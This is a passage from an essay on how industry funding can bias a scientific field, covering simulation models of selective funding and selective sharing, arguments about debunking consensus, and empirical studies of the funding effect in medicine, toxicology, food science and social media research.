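Here s is the scientist under consideration, a is the decision to fund or not, and r is the reward, which depends on whether the result suited the company. The discount factor γ, set at 0.5, is the weight on the best value available at the next decision. The learning rate α determines how much a new result changes the old value.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto expected ignorance to protect the community, but it didn't. When the company was the only funder, scientists moved away from the truth, and where methods varied enough, many came to believe the opposite. (A second funder that paid at random delayed this.)

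The learning rate was 1.05, whereas the normal range is 0 to 1. At 1, the company would discard the old value entirely. At 1.05, if we take the printed rule literally, the old value gets a weight of −0.05, so the company judges a scientist almost entirely by recent results and counts a good record slightly against them. The company also makes half of its decisions at random. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto say that α and γ seemed to affect only the speed of convergence, but they leave exploring the settings more fully to future work.

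The main result probably doesn't depend on the odd setting. Suppose a funder knew which methods usually gave the answer it wanted, but still made half of its decisions by tossing a coin. If the standard deviation in how often methods support the truth were 0.1, about 51% of the studies it paid for would support the truth, which is close to a tie. If it were 0.2, the figure would be about 46%, so most of the studies would support the wrong conclusion. But a standard deviation of 0.2 is very large. About one scientist in six would be using a method that supports the truth less than 35% of the time.

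This model also has no turnover. The same 100 scientists use the same methods in every cycle, so the company changes which studies exist without changing who is in the field. The model is therefore useful for testing whether a funder can find congenial researchers, but it doesn't test whether their students would take over the field.

### Selecting results instead of researchers

A company can also leave research alone and choose which results people hear about. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this strategy, which the tobacco industry used. The scientists in the model have no methodological bias and share all their results with their neighbours. Policymakers, who start out sceptical, listen to some of the scientists and to a propagandist. The propagandist passes on genuine results, but only those that happen to favour the wrong conclusion.

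In many of the simulations, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. In one typical setting, an old treatment works 50% of the time and a new one 55%, and 20 scientists each try the new one on ten patients per round. By chance, about 26% of these small studies will show fewer than five successes, so the propagandist has about five misleading results to pass on to the policymakers in every round.

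On average, an ordinary result multiplies a policymaker's odds in favour of the new treatment by about 1.2, while a misleading one multiplies them by about 0.54. A policymaker who listened only to ten scientists would see the odds rise about sevenfold per round. The propagandist's five reports divide the odds by more than 20, so the odds end the round at about a third of their starting value. At these settings, a policymaker would have to follow at least 16 of the 20 scientists for the odds to move toward the truth.

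Larger studies make the propagandist's job much harder. With 100 patients per study, about 13% of results are misleading, and with 1,000, fewer than one in a thousand are. If policymakers can follow only a fixed number of scientists, adding scientists to the field often makes the policymakers easier to mislead, because it gives the propagandist more misleading results to choose from. The career rewards that Smaldino and McElreath describe would also produce such results.

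Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run experiments and publish only the convenient ones. With enough money for 1,000 patients, the propagandist did best by running 1,000 one-patient studies and reporting only the failures, about 450 in this example. But sharing other people's results often worked better, especially when the field was large and the question hard. Sharing is also cheaper and harder to detect.

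A government that asked scientists what they believed would learn the truth in the selective-sharing model, but not in Holman and Bruner's model, where the scientists themselves have been misled. Reading the complete literature is a good defence against selective sharing but a poor one against selective funding, which changes what the literature contains. The two practices can also reinforce each other because, as Weatherall and colleagues point out, a company that funds congenial researchers will have more favourable results to publicise.

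They also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who had no wish to mislead anyone and reported one study on each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but usually much more slowly than if they had seen all the results.

### What two options leave out

These models reduce science to a choice between two options, or between a hypothesis and its denial. That suits some drug trials, where the question is fixed and each patient counts as a success or a failure, but it suits other research less well. The scientists in the models can't argue about methods, explain why two results conflict, or think of a third option. They also can't use different kinds of evidence, such as the heart-monitor recordings that made Morganroth's surrogate plausible.

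Schöppl's *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* (2025) replaces the two options with a network of causes. In this simulation, 30 agents investigate one hypothesis by uncovering nine pieces of evidence and passing them on as arguments. Three of the nine tend to be present when the hypothesis is true, three tend to be absent, and three are uninformative on their own. The agents know how the hypothesis and all the evidence are connected, so they always interpret a piece of evidence correctly.

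Schöppl then put a quarter of the agents under industry influence of one of two kinds:

- Obfuscating agents investigated the least informative evidence first. The field's average error rose above that of an uninfluenced community after about ten steps, and the difference had not quite disappeared after 100. Their arguments were true, but they took up time and attention that others needed for more useful ones.
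- Misleading agents shared only true findings that happened to point the wrong way. This did more harm, roughly doubling the average error between steps 10 and 50. In about a fifth of the runs they could do nothing, because no such findings existed.

In both cases, most of the damage faded as the other agents found the remaining evidence. In the models of Weatherall and colleagues and of Holman and Bruner, misleading results never run out, whereas this simulation has only nine facts to discover. Schöppl regards this as a best case and expects industry influence to do more harm in reality. That is plausible, since real agents are less rational and real companies can pay for new studies indefinitely. But industry agents remain 25% of the total throughout and gain no students or prestige, so the simulation does not test selection. It shows that accurate research on uninformative questions can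 delay a field, even if everyone reasons perfectly.

Funding, like the ease of teaching a method, can affect which dangers a field investigates. The two-option models can't represent this problem at all, though the obfuscating agents come closest to it. Where the feared event has never happened, researchers also have no equivalent of the 75 patients per round to learn from, and the choice of method matters even more.

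In *Networks and Values*, a survey of such models, Korf and O'Connor warn against using them to predict directly what real communities will do. They treat the models as aids to reasoning, much like rigorous thought experiments. Used this way, the models count against the common view that companies may choose whom to fund as long as they don't interfere with the research. Korf has argued that this choice soon affects the research itself. Scientists who receive more money produce more results, which shape what their colleagues believe and therefore how they judge later evidence. A contract that guarantees complete freedom to publish would do nothing to prevent this.

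## Must anyone want the result?

In both simulations of industrial selection, the scientists are honest, but the company pays for research because it likes the answers. A field could have the same bias even if its funders didn't care what researchers conclude. The equations in Holman and Bruner's model include a rule that adds trials for every scientist whose method rates the drug above a cut-off, but no motive for the rule. Any other rule that picked the same scientists would give the same results.

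In trials of the heart drugs, counting extra heartbeats was much quicker and cheaper than counting deaths, so a company that only wanted cheap trials would also have hired Morganroth and Winkle. The real companies did care about the answer, so this was not a case of undirected selection. But the difference in cost could have favoured the misleading method even if they hadn't cared.

The invented field of ten groups, five with estimates of 10% and five with estimates of 30%, shows how this could happen. Suppose a manufacturer now funds any group whose work helps its engineers improve the product, and nobody at the company reads the estimates. Four of the five low-estimate groups qualify, as do two of the five high-estimate groups. Each funded group trains three successors, and each of the others trains two.

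| Estimate | Funded groups | Other groups | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 1 | 4 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 14 |
| 30% | 2 | 3 | 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12 |

The field's average falls from 20% to (14 × 10 + 12 × 30)/26, or about 19.2%. If the same pattern continues for ten generations, the average falls to about 13.5%. If three groups of each kind had qualified, it would have stayed at 20%.

The useful groups may give lower estimates for an innocent reason. Perhaps they search the existing product for particular faults, which gives the engineers a list of repairs but misses faults nobody thought to look for. The other groups may study what could happen if everyone used the product for decades, and have little to offer an engineer. The company has a sensible reason to prefer the first kind of work, and it would be strange to accuse anyone of misconduct.

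### The argument in five premises

The general argument applies Lewontin's conditions for selection to estimates of a danger and adds a premise about evidence. Stated for a bias towards low estimates, it runs as follows:

1. Research groups hold different views about how large a danger is.
2. The people whom a group trains or influences tend to take over its view.
3. Some groups get more money, jobs and students than others.
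4. Groups that think the danger small do better, on average, than groups that think it large.
5. Evidence corrects the field more slowly than selection shifts it.

If all five are true and the danger is in fact large, the field will come to underestimate it, whatever anyone intends.

Few people would deny that views differ in a field that studies an uncertain danger, but a common defence of industry research comes close to denying it. Holman and Bruner quote three industry scientists, Brain, Stavely and Ortego, who called suspicion of company researchers "completely irrational" because scientists in industry, government and universities come from the same schools and laboratories and had the same mentors. If a shared education gave everyone the same methods, there would be no differences in method to select among. But the cardiologists of the 1980s disagreed about what to measure even though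 they shared a profession.

Anecdotal evidence suggests that views pass from teacher to student even where everyone knows the opposing arguments. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) recounts the case of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose in 1961 to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is, while those from Harvard tended to reject it.

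The effect of selection depends heavily on how often students keep their teachers' methods. If every student in the ten-group example does so, the average estimate will eventually approach 10%. If half of the students instead choose between the two methods by tossing a coin, the share using the low-estimate method settles at about 54% and the average estimate at about 19.2%. So selection may do little harm in a field where students often choose their methods independently of their teachers.

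It is not obvious how much companies contribute to some research groups doing better than others. *What, Me Worry?* (2021) summarizes thirty years of research-policy studies on academics who work with industry. These academics tend to publish more than their colleagues, but the studies disagree on whether their work is better. Moderate involvement with companies improves a researcher's reputation and success in winning public grants, while heavy involvement harms their reputation. One study found that productivity fell once companies took part in more than 30–40% of a researcher's projects.

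Holman and Bruner added a funder to their simulation that had no stake in the drug. When this funder supported the most productive scientists, the community became less reliable, because company money had helped make those scientists productive. A public agency can therefore increase an advantage that began with company money.

Most disputes over a real field will probably be about whether success correlates with the conclusion. The research-policy studies can't settle this, since they count papers and rank journals but don't record what the papers conclude. The correlation could also have the opposite sign, because a firm that sells safety equipment or a charity that raises money by warning people may find pessimists more useful. And the correlation has to last, since a single round of funding like the one in the table could easily be drift. If the manufacturer had picked six of the ten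 groups by lot, it would have picked at least four of the low-estimate groups about 26% of the time.

### The race between selection and evidence

In the example, low-estimate groups train an average of 2.8 successors each and high-estimate groups train 2.4. Selection therefore multiplies the ratio of low-estimate to high-estimate groups by 2.8/2.4, or about 1.17, in each generation. If the true probability of harm is 30%, the field moves towards the truth only if evidence reduces this ratio by a larger factor. In the first generation, 14 students learn the low-estimate method and 12 learn the high-estimate method. If one of the 14 switches because of the evidence, the field returns to an even split, so at least two must switch for it to move towards the truth.

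In many fields this won't be difficult. If a generation of researchers lasts ten years, a factor of 1.17 amounts to only about 1.6% a year. A decisive trial like CAST can undo decades of such selection at once. Selection is more dangerous in a young field that doubles in size every few years, because newcomers arrive faster than evidence. It is also more dangerous where the harm is rare, delayed or unprecedented.

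Weak evidence may also do more than delay a field's acceptance of the truth. Suppose that in each generation, evidence persuades a fixed share of students in low-estimate groups to switch, and nobody switches the other way.

| Share of low-estimate students who switch | Where the low-estimate share settles | Field's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 86% | 12.8% |
| 5% | 65% | 17% |
| 10% | 30% | 24% |
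| 1 in 7 or more | 0% | 30% |

With 5% switching, honest people change their minds in every generation, always in the right direction, but about two-thirds of the field remains wrong indefinitely because new recruits to the mistaken method replace the converts as fast as they leave. An observer who saw only the converts might think the field was correcting itself.

In practice, the groups with the most money also produce the most evidence, so the funding that speeds up selection may also slow the correction. The table leaves this out because it treats evidence as coming from outside.

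### When the tests are weak

The economist Milton Friedman argued that the lack of experiments in the social sciences slows the removal of false theories but doesn't prevent it. *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) tests this claim with a model in which established scientists decide who may join them.

The model has two paradigms, or basic ways of explaining a subject. One describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Tenured scientists train students, who keep their teacher's paradigm for life. A randomly chosen tenured scientist then decides whether each student gets a permanent post.

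An unbiased judge would reject a candidate from the better paradigm with probability α and one from the worse paradigm with a higher probability, 1 − β, because a better paradigm tends to lead to better work. Akerlof and Michaillat call 1 − β the power of the science. Real judges also favour their own side, by an amount ε:

- A candidate from the better paradigm faces rejection with probability (1 − ε)α if the judge shares that paradigm and (1 + ε)α if not.
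- A candidate from the worse paradigm gets the post with probability (1 + ε)β if the judge shares that paradigm and (1 − ε)β if not.

If σ is the share of tenured scientists who hold the better paradigm and λ is the rate at which each of them trains students, the share changes at the rate

dσ/dt = λσ(1 − σ)J(σ), where J(σ) = 1 − (1 + ε)(α + β) + 2ε(α + β)σ

J is the difference between the two kinds of candidates' chances of getting a post. When J is positive, the better paradigm spreads. Without favouritism (ε = 0), J equals 1 − α − β, which is always positive, so the better paradigm always prevails eventually, as Friedman thought.

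With favouritism, the result depends on power. Take α = 0.4, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.2. Unbiased judges would give posts to 60% of candidates from the better paradigm and 50% of the others. But if only a tenth of the tenured scientists hold the better paradigm, its candidates usually face a hostile judge. About 54% of them succeed, compared with 58% of their rivals, and the better paradigm dies out. With α and ε unchanged, it needs the following share of tenured scientists at the start to survive:

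| Power | Share needed |
|---|---|
| 42% | 45% |
| 45% | 37% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 55% | 6% |
| 57% or more | any |

Both sides are equally biased here, and neither wants the field to be wrong. The worse paradigm wins because it started with more judges. Akerlof and Michaillat report that it can still win when committees make the decisions, and even when scientists who hold the better paradigm train more students or favour their own side more strongly.

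They compare this with experiments in which entomologists put two species of flour beetle in a jar. One of the two always died out, but not always the one that did worse when living alone. The beetles ate the other species' eggs more readily than their own. *Beetles*, an earlier version of the paper, applies the idea to hierarchical organizations, where biased promotion can leave people with mistaken views in charge.

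Akerlof and Michaillat's closest real example of undirected selection is radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation for breast cancer that American surgeons adopted in the 1890s. In 1961 the surgeon George Crile published matched statistics showing that patients survived no longer after it than after much smaller operations. In 1968 it still made up 86% of surgical treatments for the disease. A randomized trial confirmed Crile's finding in 1981. Akerlof and Michaillat attribute the delay in abandoning the operation partly to how surgeons admitted new colleagues. Trainees had to perform radical mastectomies well, and the evidence on whether the operation helped patients played no part. It is reasonable to require surgeons to have this skill, but selecting them for it also passes on the belief that the operation is worth doing.

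Akerlof and Michaillat chose this and three other cases to illustrate the model, knowing which side was right, so the cases don't show how often false paradigms persist. The model is also too pessimistic because it assumes that scientists never change sides. On the other hand, Friedman's conclusion holds in the unbiased version only because better work earns more posts. If posts also depend on usefulness to a manufacturer, a false paradigm can prevail even without favouritism.

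Such a contest can be close, as the numbers above show. With α = 0.4, a power of 50% and no favouritism, the better paradigm's odds grow by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 in each generation of training and hiring. If usefulness favours the worse paradigm by a factor of 1.17, as in the ten-group example, the better one still wins, but it takes about 78 generations instead of 12 to go from half of the field to 90%. At a power of 45%, the better paradigm's advantage is only 0.6/0.55, or about 1.09, which is less than 1.17, so it loses.

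### Could the favoured view still be true?

Suppose all five premises hold for some field, and its members now agree that a product is fairly safe. They may well be right. Rejecting a belief merely because of its origin is known as the genetic fallacy. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a belief that the cat is on the mat. If the cat is there, the belief is true, even if a blow to the head caused it.

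Klement adds that an unreliable origin seldom shows a belief to be false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right half the time. To infer that a belief is probably false, one would need to show that it came from a process that is wrong more often than right, and such processes are rare. Selection on usefulness isn't normally one, since it favours the same answer whether or not that answer is true.

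But a belief's origins do matter when someone treats the fact that people hold it as evidence that it is true. People often reason that experts agree a product is safe, that the best explanation of their agreement is that they have studied the evidence, and that the product is therefore probably safe. Klement considers this reasoning legitimate, but a better explanation of the agreement can legitimately defeat it. He compares it to assuming that a man in a business suit who walks into a shop means to buy something, an assumption one would drop after noticing his ski mask and pistol.

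Some invented probabilities show how much difference a rival explanation can make. Suppose experts would come to agree that a product is safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 30% of the time if it were dangerous. For someone who began with even odds, their agreement raises the probability of safety to 75%. Now suppose selection would produce the same agreement 80% of the time even if the product were dangerous. The agreement then raises the probability only to about 53%, which makes it very weak evidence of safety, though not evidence of danger.

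In such a field, the size of the majority adds little evidence that its estimate is right. In the original version of the ten-group example, 1,215 groups gave the low estimate after five generations, but all of them had inherited it from the same five groups. Their agreement is stronger evidence than that of the original five only if they have checked the estimate themselves.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning debunking, and they disagree about how much it should affect the person who holds the belief. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people with good reasons for a belief could regard the upbringing that led them to it as good luck. Vavova replies that evidence of one's own error is still evidence. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the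 capital. She concludes that learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief should reduce confidence in it, but only when it gives a reason to suspect a mistake.

In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) distinguishes information that merely helps to explain a belief from a person's grounds for it. His memory that a friend's baby is called Owen causes him to believe that the baby is a boy, but it is also a good reason to believe it. According to Vavova, White holds that irrelevant influences are worrying only because of what accompanies them, such as disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry because able philosophers at Harvard disagreed with him, not because he went to Oxford.

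Selection would matter even if White is right, because it makes disagreement harder to notice. In the original example, the groups with the high estimate shrink from half the field to about 12% without anyone answering their arguments. A newcomer who judged the strength of the opposing case by how often she met its defenders would be badly misled.

How much a person should revise a belief also depends on why they hold it. In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip discusses a billionaire who sincerely concludes that income tax is theft. Worsnip argues that the belief's convenience is a reason to be less confident in it, because it suggests that the billionaire's desires have steered his reasoning. A pure composition effect gives no reason for this suspicion, so a researcher in such a field needs to give less weight only to how many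 colleagues agree with her. An outsider whose only evidence is what most experts think has more to revise than she does.

The selection argument is easy to misuse. Anyone who dislikes a consensus can make up a story about who paid for it, and people who warn of a danger may themselves depend on donors who already fear it. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, argues that dismissing opponents as biased often isn't reasonable, given what is needed to support the charge and how people tend to judge bias. A critic who blames selection needs evidence for all five premises, but has usually shown only that some researchers have more money than others.

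One can check a consensus instead of simply trusting or discarding it. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) describes grey cases, in which the origin of a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving the belief up, and argues that the worry is then a reason to inquire further. In the ten-group example, the best place to start would be the possible harms that only the unfunded groups were studying.

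## What happened in other fields that study harm?

The premise that groups with reassuring conclusions do better than groups with alarming ones is hard to test directly. Researchers have much more often measured a related pattern called the funding effect, in which studies paid for by a manufacturer tend to produce results that favour its product. The term does not imply a particular cause. The manufacturer may have picked researchers whose methods already suited it (a composition effect), or its money may have changed what they did (an influence effect). Whether it meant to mislead anyone is a separate question.

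*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes how analysts usually measure the effect. They collect trials of a class of drugs, sort them by declared funding source and compare the outcomes. Researchers have published hundreds of these comparisons since the mid-1990s. Their designers often think of company money as a treatment and the medical literature as the patient. But a good drug trial assigns treatment at random, whereas companies choose whom to fund.

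### Favourable results from well-run trials

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues brought many of these comparisons together in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. The 2017 update included 75 papers on drugs and medical devices.

| Sponsored studies compared with others | Papers | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
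|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 25 | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) |
| Conclusions favour the product | 29 | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) |
| Results on harms favour the product | 4 | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) |
| Blinding is adequate | 13 | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) |
| Conclusions agree with results | 6 | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as the others. If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The figure for harms matters most for research on risk, but it is by far the least certain. It rests on four papers, and its confidence interval includes large effects in either direction.

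The sponsored studies scored at least as well on quality as the other studies. The Cochrane reviewers found no difference in the risk of bias from randomisation, loss of patients during the study or selective reporting of outcomes. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment.

A study can score well on a quality checklist and still favour its sponsor, because the checklist tests how fairly researchers made a comparison, and the sponsor's advantage may lie in the choice of comparison. Suppose a company tests its new painkiller against an inadequate dose of an old one. The investigators can randomise perfectly and keep everyone blinded, and the new drug will still look better. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reports that, according to the reviewers, a sponsor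 can affect the outcome through the framing of the question, the design of the study, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions.

Some of the gap could exist without any bias. Large trials are expensive, so a sensible company will pay for them mainly when it already has reason to think the drug works, and its trials would then succeed more often. But this can't easily explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often. That looks more like influence, or like a preference for enthusiastic authors.

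Comparing trials that all had some company money doesn't settle the question either. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of 303 trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's treatment, against 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding. The outside funders may have restrained the companies, or they may have joined trials of treatments that were less certain to work. Both percentages are probably high partly because doctors cite successes more than failures.

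All these studies also can't detect a bias that sponsored and independent research share, because they only compare the two. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials comparing statins, which lower cholesterol, with other drugs. About half declared industry funding, but 189 of the 192 reported only surrogate outcomes. If a surrogate is misleading, as it was with the antiarrhythmic drugs, it misleads everyone who uses it, whoever funds them. A study could then measure no funding effect even though the field's conclusions are badly wrong.

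### What the tobacco companies intended

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published a study of why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reached different conclusions. Reviews make a useful test because reviewers can all draw on the same published research. A small sample or a bad choice of laboratory animal can't explain why two reviewers disagree, although the reviewers may still include different studies or judge them differently. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as evidence that scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer.

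A correlation of this kind doesn't show what the scientists believed before the industry paid them. The evidence about what the companies wanted is much better, because court cases made their internal documents public. In *What is Epistemically Wrong with Research Affected by Sponsorship Bias*, Reutlinger quotes a 1969 memo in which the company Brown & Williamson wrote "doubt is our product".

He also quotes Sheldon Sommers, a scientist paid by the industry's Council for Tobacco Research. Sommers told a court in 1985 that smoking was not a cause of lung cancer "in the scientific sense", because a cause had to be both necessary and sufficient for its effect. Some smokers never get lung cancer and some people who never smoked do, so no amount of statistical evidence could have met his standard. Reutlinger considers the standard mistaken or at least questionable, but Sommers may well have held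 it sincerely for years. If he did, the industry's deliberate strategy had no influence on his opinion. Proof that a company set out to mislead people therefore doesn't show that it changed any scientist's mind.

### Bisphenol A and the choice of rat

Bisphenol A is used in hard plastics and the resin that lines food cans, and it can act like the hormone oestrogen. In *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A* (2005), Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes reviewed the 115 low-dose animal studies that existed by the end of 2004, of which 94 reported significant effects. The split by funding is the most extreme in this literature. The first row below gives the counts from vom Saal's *Low-dose BPA* (2005), and the second gives the counts Reutlinger quotes.

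| Studies reporting effects | Government-funded | Industry-funded |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 94 of 104 | 0 of 11 |
| Without one strain of rat | 94 of 98 | 0 of 8 |

The strain is the CD-SD rat. Critics said that it responds weakly to oestrogens, so a study that used it would find no effect whether or not the chemical was harmful. Philosophers often use the case to show how a choice of method can serve a sponsor. But the two rows of the table suggest that the strain explains little of the industry-funded results. Only three of the 11 industry-funded studies used it, and the other eight also found no effect. Of the ten government-funded studies that found no effect, six used the strain.

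Vom Saal and Hughes also make a charge about positive controls, which are substances that researchers already know to have the effect in question. If the animals don't respond to the positive control, the test can't show that anything else is safe. They say that two industry-funded studies gave some animals the synthetic oestrogen DES for this purpose and saw no response, that the published articles didn't identify DES as a positive control, and that later industry-funded studies left such controls out. If this account is right, a composition effect can't be the whole explanation. Sponsors may simply have found it convenient to hire laboratories that had always used an insensitive rat, but a laboratory that omits a control because the result is unwelcome is choosing what readers learn.

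Others dispute the criticism of the strain. *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* points out that the US National Toxicology Program gave low doses of two other oestrogenic substances to SD rats over several generations and did detect effects. Hengstler, Foth and colleagues (2011), in *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards*, also rejected the argument and cited failed attempts to repeat low-dose findings. (Two of the nine authors worked for drug companies, and most of the others for public institutes or universities.)

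The 90% rate among government-funded studies may also be too high, since an academic who finds that a low dose does nothing may never publish the result. The gap shows that something besides the chemical affected the results, but not which group was closer to the truth. Vom Saal was hardly neutral, since his own mouse experiments were among those that found effects.

He accused the plastics industry of copying the tobacco companies' strategy. A researcher quoted in *The Toxic Origins of Disease* complained more specifically that the chemical industry had responded to early findings by hiring corporate laboratories that didn't know how to do the work. That would be selection by ability, and the laboratories could have been honest.

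Regulators gave the industry's studies extra weight because they met a formal standard, a reason similar to one seen in the drug trials. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* argues that agencies declared current exposures safe mainly on the basis of a few industry-funded studies that followed Good Laboratory Practice, which governs how laboratories conduct and record their work. A study can follow this standard and still use a test that is too insensitive to detect harm. A rule that admits only these studies can also select among researchers, because university laboratories seldom work to the standard, while commercial ones sell it as a service.

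### The same author with and without funding

If companies mainly choose topics that suit them, the research they sponsor should be concentrated on topics with favorable findings. Rao (2021), in *Industry-Funded Research and Bias in Food Science*, tested this on research into whole grains, including oats, rice and quinoa. Online workers read about 3,500 abstracts, with five workers per abstract, and scored them as good for health (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1). Rao took the topics from the keywords in a publication database.

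Companies were no more likely to fund work on topics where independent studies had found favorable results. Within a topic, though, company-funded studies scored 0.083 points higher than independent ones. Rao describes this as 4.1% more positive, because the scale is two points wide. Moving about eight in every hundred abstracts from neutral to good would produce the same difference.

The effect did not simply grow with the share of papers that industry funded. Oats had the largest share, 13%, but showed almost no difference. Corn, rice and wheat, which had more industry-funded papers in total, showed a difference of 8% to 9%. As in medicine, the sponsored papers looked no worse than the others. They appeared in slightly more prominent journals, and their abstracts mentioned randomisation more often.

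Rao then compared papers that the same authors had written on the same topic with and without company money. Companies' choice of whom to fund can't explain a difference within one person's work, so this comparison comes closer than the others to isolating the money's influence. Across all grains, the sponsored papers scored 3.6% higher, but this could easily be due to chance. For corn, rice and wheat, the difference was 12% and statistically significant. That figure calls for some caution because Rao focused on these three grains after finding that they produced most of the main result. Companies may also have known which of an author's projects were likely to turn out well.

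The finding on topics is evidence against the idea that industry always steers research towards favourable results. But whole grains are a weak test of that idea, because independent studies of them are already mostly favourable and a cereal company has little to steer away from. A single keyword is also a coarse measure of a topic, since two studies that share the keyword "cholesterol" may address quite different questions.

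### Accurate research on another cause

For years Coca-Cola funded and publicised research on how exercise affects weight. In *Industrial Distraction*, O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) note that the company's critics worried that good research on exercise would draw attention away from sugar. The critics did not accuse the researchers of fraud or even of bad science. The paper uses a small causal model to show that industrial distraction does not require false results or an irrational audience.

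In the model, obesity in a population may rise because of sugary drinks, because of sedentary lives, or because of both. The probability of a rise is 0.1 if neither is a cause, 0.8 if one of them is, and 0.9 if both are. A perfectly rational member of the public then learns things in this order:

1. At first she thinks it 60% likely that sugary drinks are a cause and 40% likely that sedentary lives are. She treats the two as independent.
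2. She learns that obesity has risen. Both causes now look more likely, at 77% for drinks and 52% for sedentary lives.
3. Sound research convinces her that sedentary lives are a cause. Her probability for drinks falls to (0.6 × 0.9)/(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8), or 63%.

The third step cancels most of what she had inferred about drinks from the rise in obesity, because she no longer needs sugar to explain that rise. This is known as explaining away, and it would work the same way whatever the company's reasons for funding the research.

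One might object that if sedentary lives do contribute to obesity, 63% is the right answer for someone with her information. O'Connor and Freeborn reply that the problem is the information she lacks. The company funds research on one cause, often one that the public has neglected, and not on the other, which gives her a lopsided view built entirely from accurate findings. The reply is convincing as long as independent researchers don't fill the gap. Sometimes a rival industry tries to fill it. While sugar producers were funding research on dietary fat and heart disease, egg and dairy groups were funding research on sugar and heart disease.

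Tobacco companies used the same technique when they publicised asbestos and air pollution as causes of lung disease. O'Connor and Freeborn describe related tactics, such as promoting a remedy that doesn't work (cigarette filters) or stressing the side effects of a policy (bird deaths from wind turbines).

They treat distraction as a cynical corporate tactic, but they also observe that it often works by industrial selection. Coca-Cola, for example, promoted the careers of academics who already favoured its message about exercise. A standard study of the funding effect would miss this kind of distraction, since sponsored and independent studies of exercise might agree perfectly. To find it, one has to count how many studies address each topic.

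### Who studies social media?

Social media companies have all the usual means of affecting research, and they also own most of the data. In their 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues list several mechanisms:

- Companies bury internal research. Documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee, showed that Meta had studied Instagram's harmful effects on teenagers' mental health.
- They publish selectively. Facebook employees reported an intervention that reduced hate speech, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of one that failed.
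- They choose favourable designs. Meta researchers who looked for benefits to well-being accepted results at p < 0.1, a looser cut-off than the usual 0.05.
- They fund academics whose methods or topics suit them, which includes industrial distraction.
- They limit outsiders' access to data.

The third mechanism is easy to miss because each choice can be respectable by itself. A study of the 2020 US election, on which Meta collaborated, found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. The researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, which is good practice, and the corrected value of 0.076 was not significant. The result would have been significant under the rule that Meta's researchers had used for benefits.

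Selective funding is the mechanism most likely to change which researchers prosper in the field, although control of data can do so too if access goes to congenial ones. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the extent of this. They collected 295 articles on social media, written by 1,210 authors and published in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They then searched public records for links between the authors and Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. A link counted if the author had worked for a company, received its money or published with its employees within the journal's required disclosure period of three to five years.

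By this measure, 49% of the articles had a tie that the authors should have disclosed. Only 20% revealed one anywhere in the text, including the list of authors' employers. Of the 227 articles whose authors stated that they had no competing interests, 42% had a tie. The most common tie was past collaboration, followed by funding.

Most individual authors (79%) had no tie, though an article counts as tied if even one of its authors has one. The Bak-Coleman team added up the years in which each author received money from a company or collaborated with it. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the total. One author had 33 company-years, with each company counted separately. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything, was 0.92. It would be at least 0.79 even if everyone with a tie had an equal share, because 79% of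 authors had none.

Authors with three or more of these articles were likely to have an industry tie, and those with six or more almost always did. Industry-tied articles also got about twice as much attention as the others, counting both citations and public mentions. Company support may advance careers, which is what selection requires, but companies may equally seek out people who are already prominent. Scientists who publish more also have more co-authors, and so more chances to acquire a tie.

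Prominent scientists judge other people's work, so the audit covered editors and reviewers too. Of 80 academic editors, 34% had a tie. Editors with ties handled papers by their own recent co-authors in 11% of the cases they oversaw, while the audit found no independent editor who did so. Among 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named, 30% had a recent tie.

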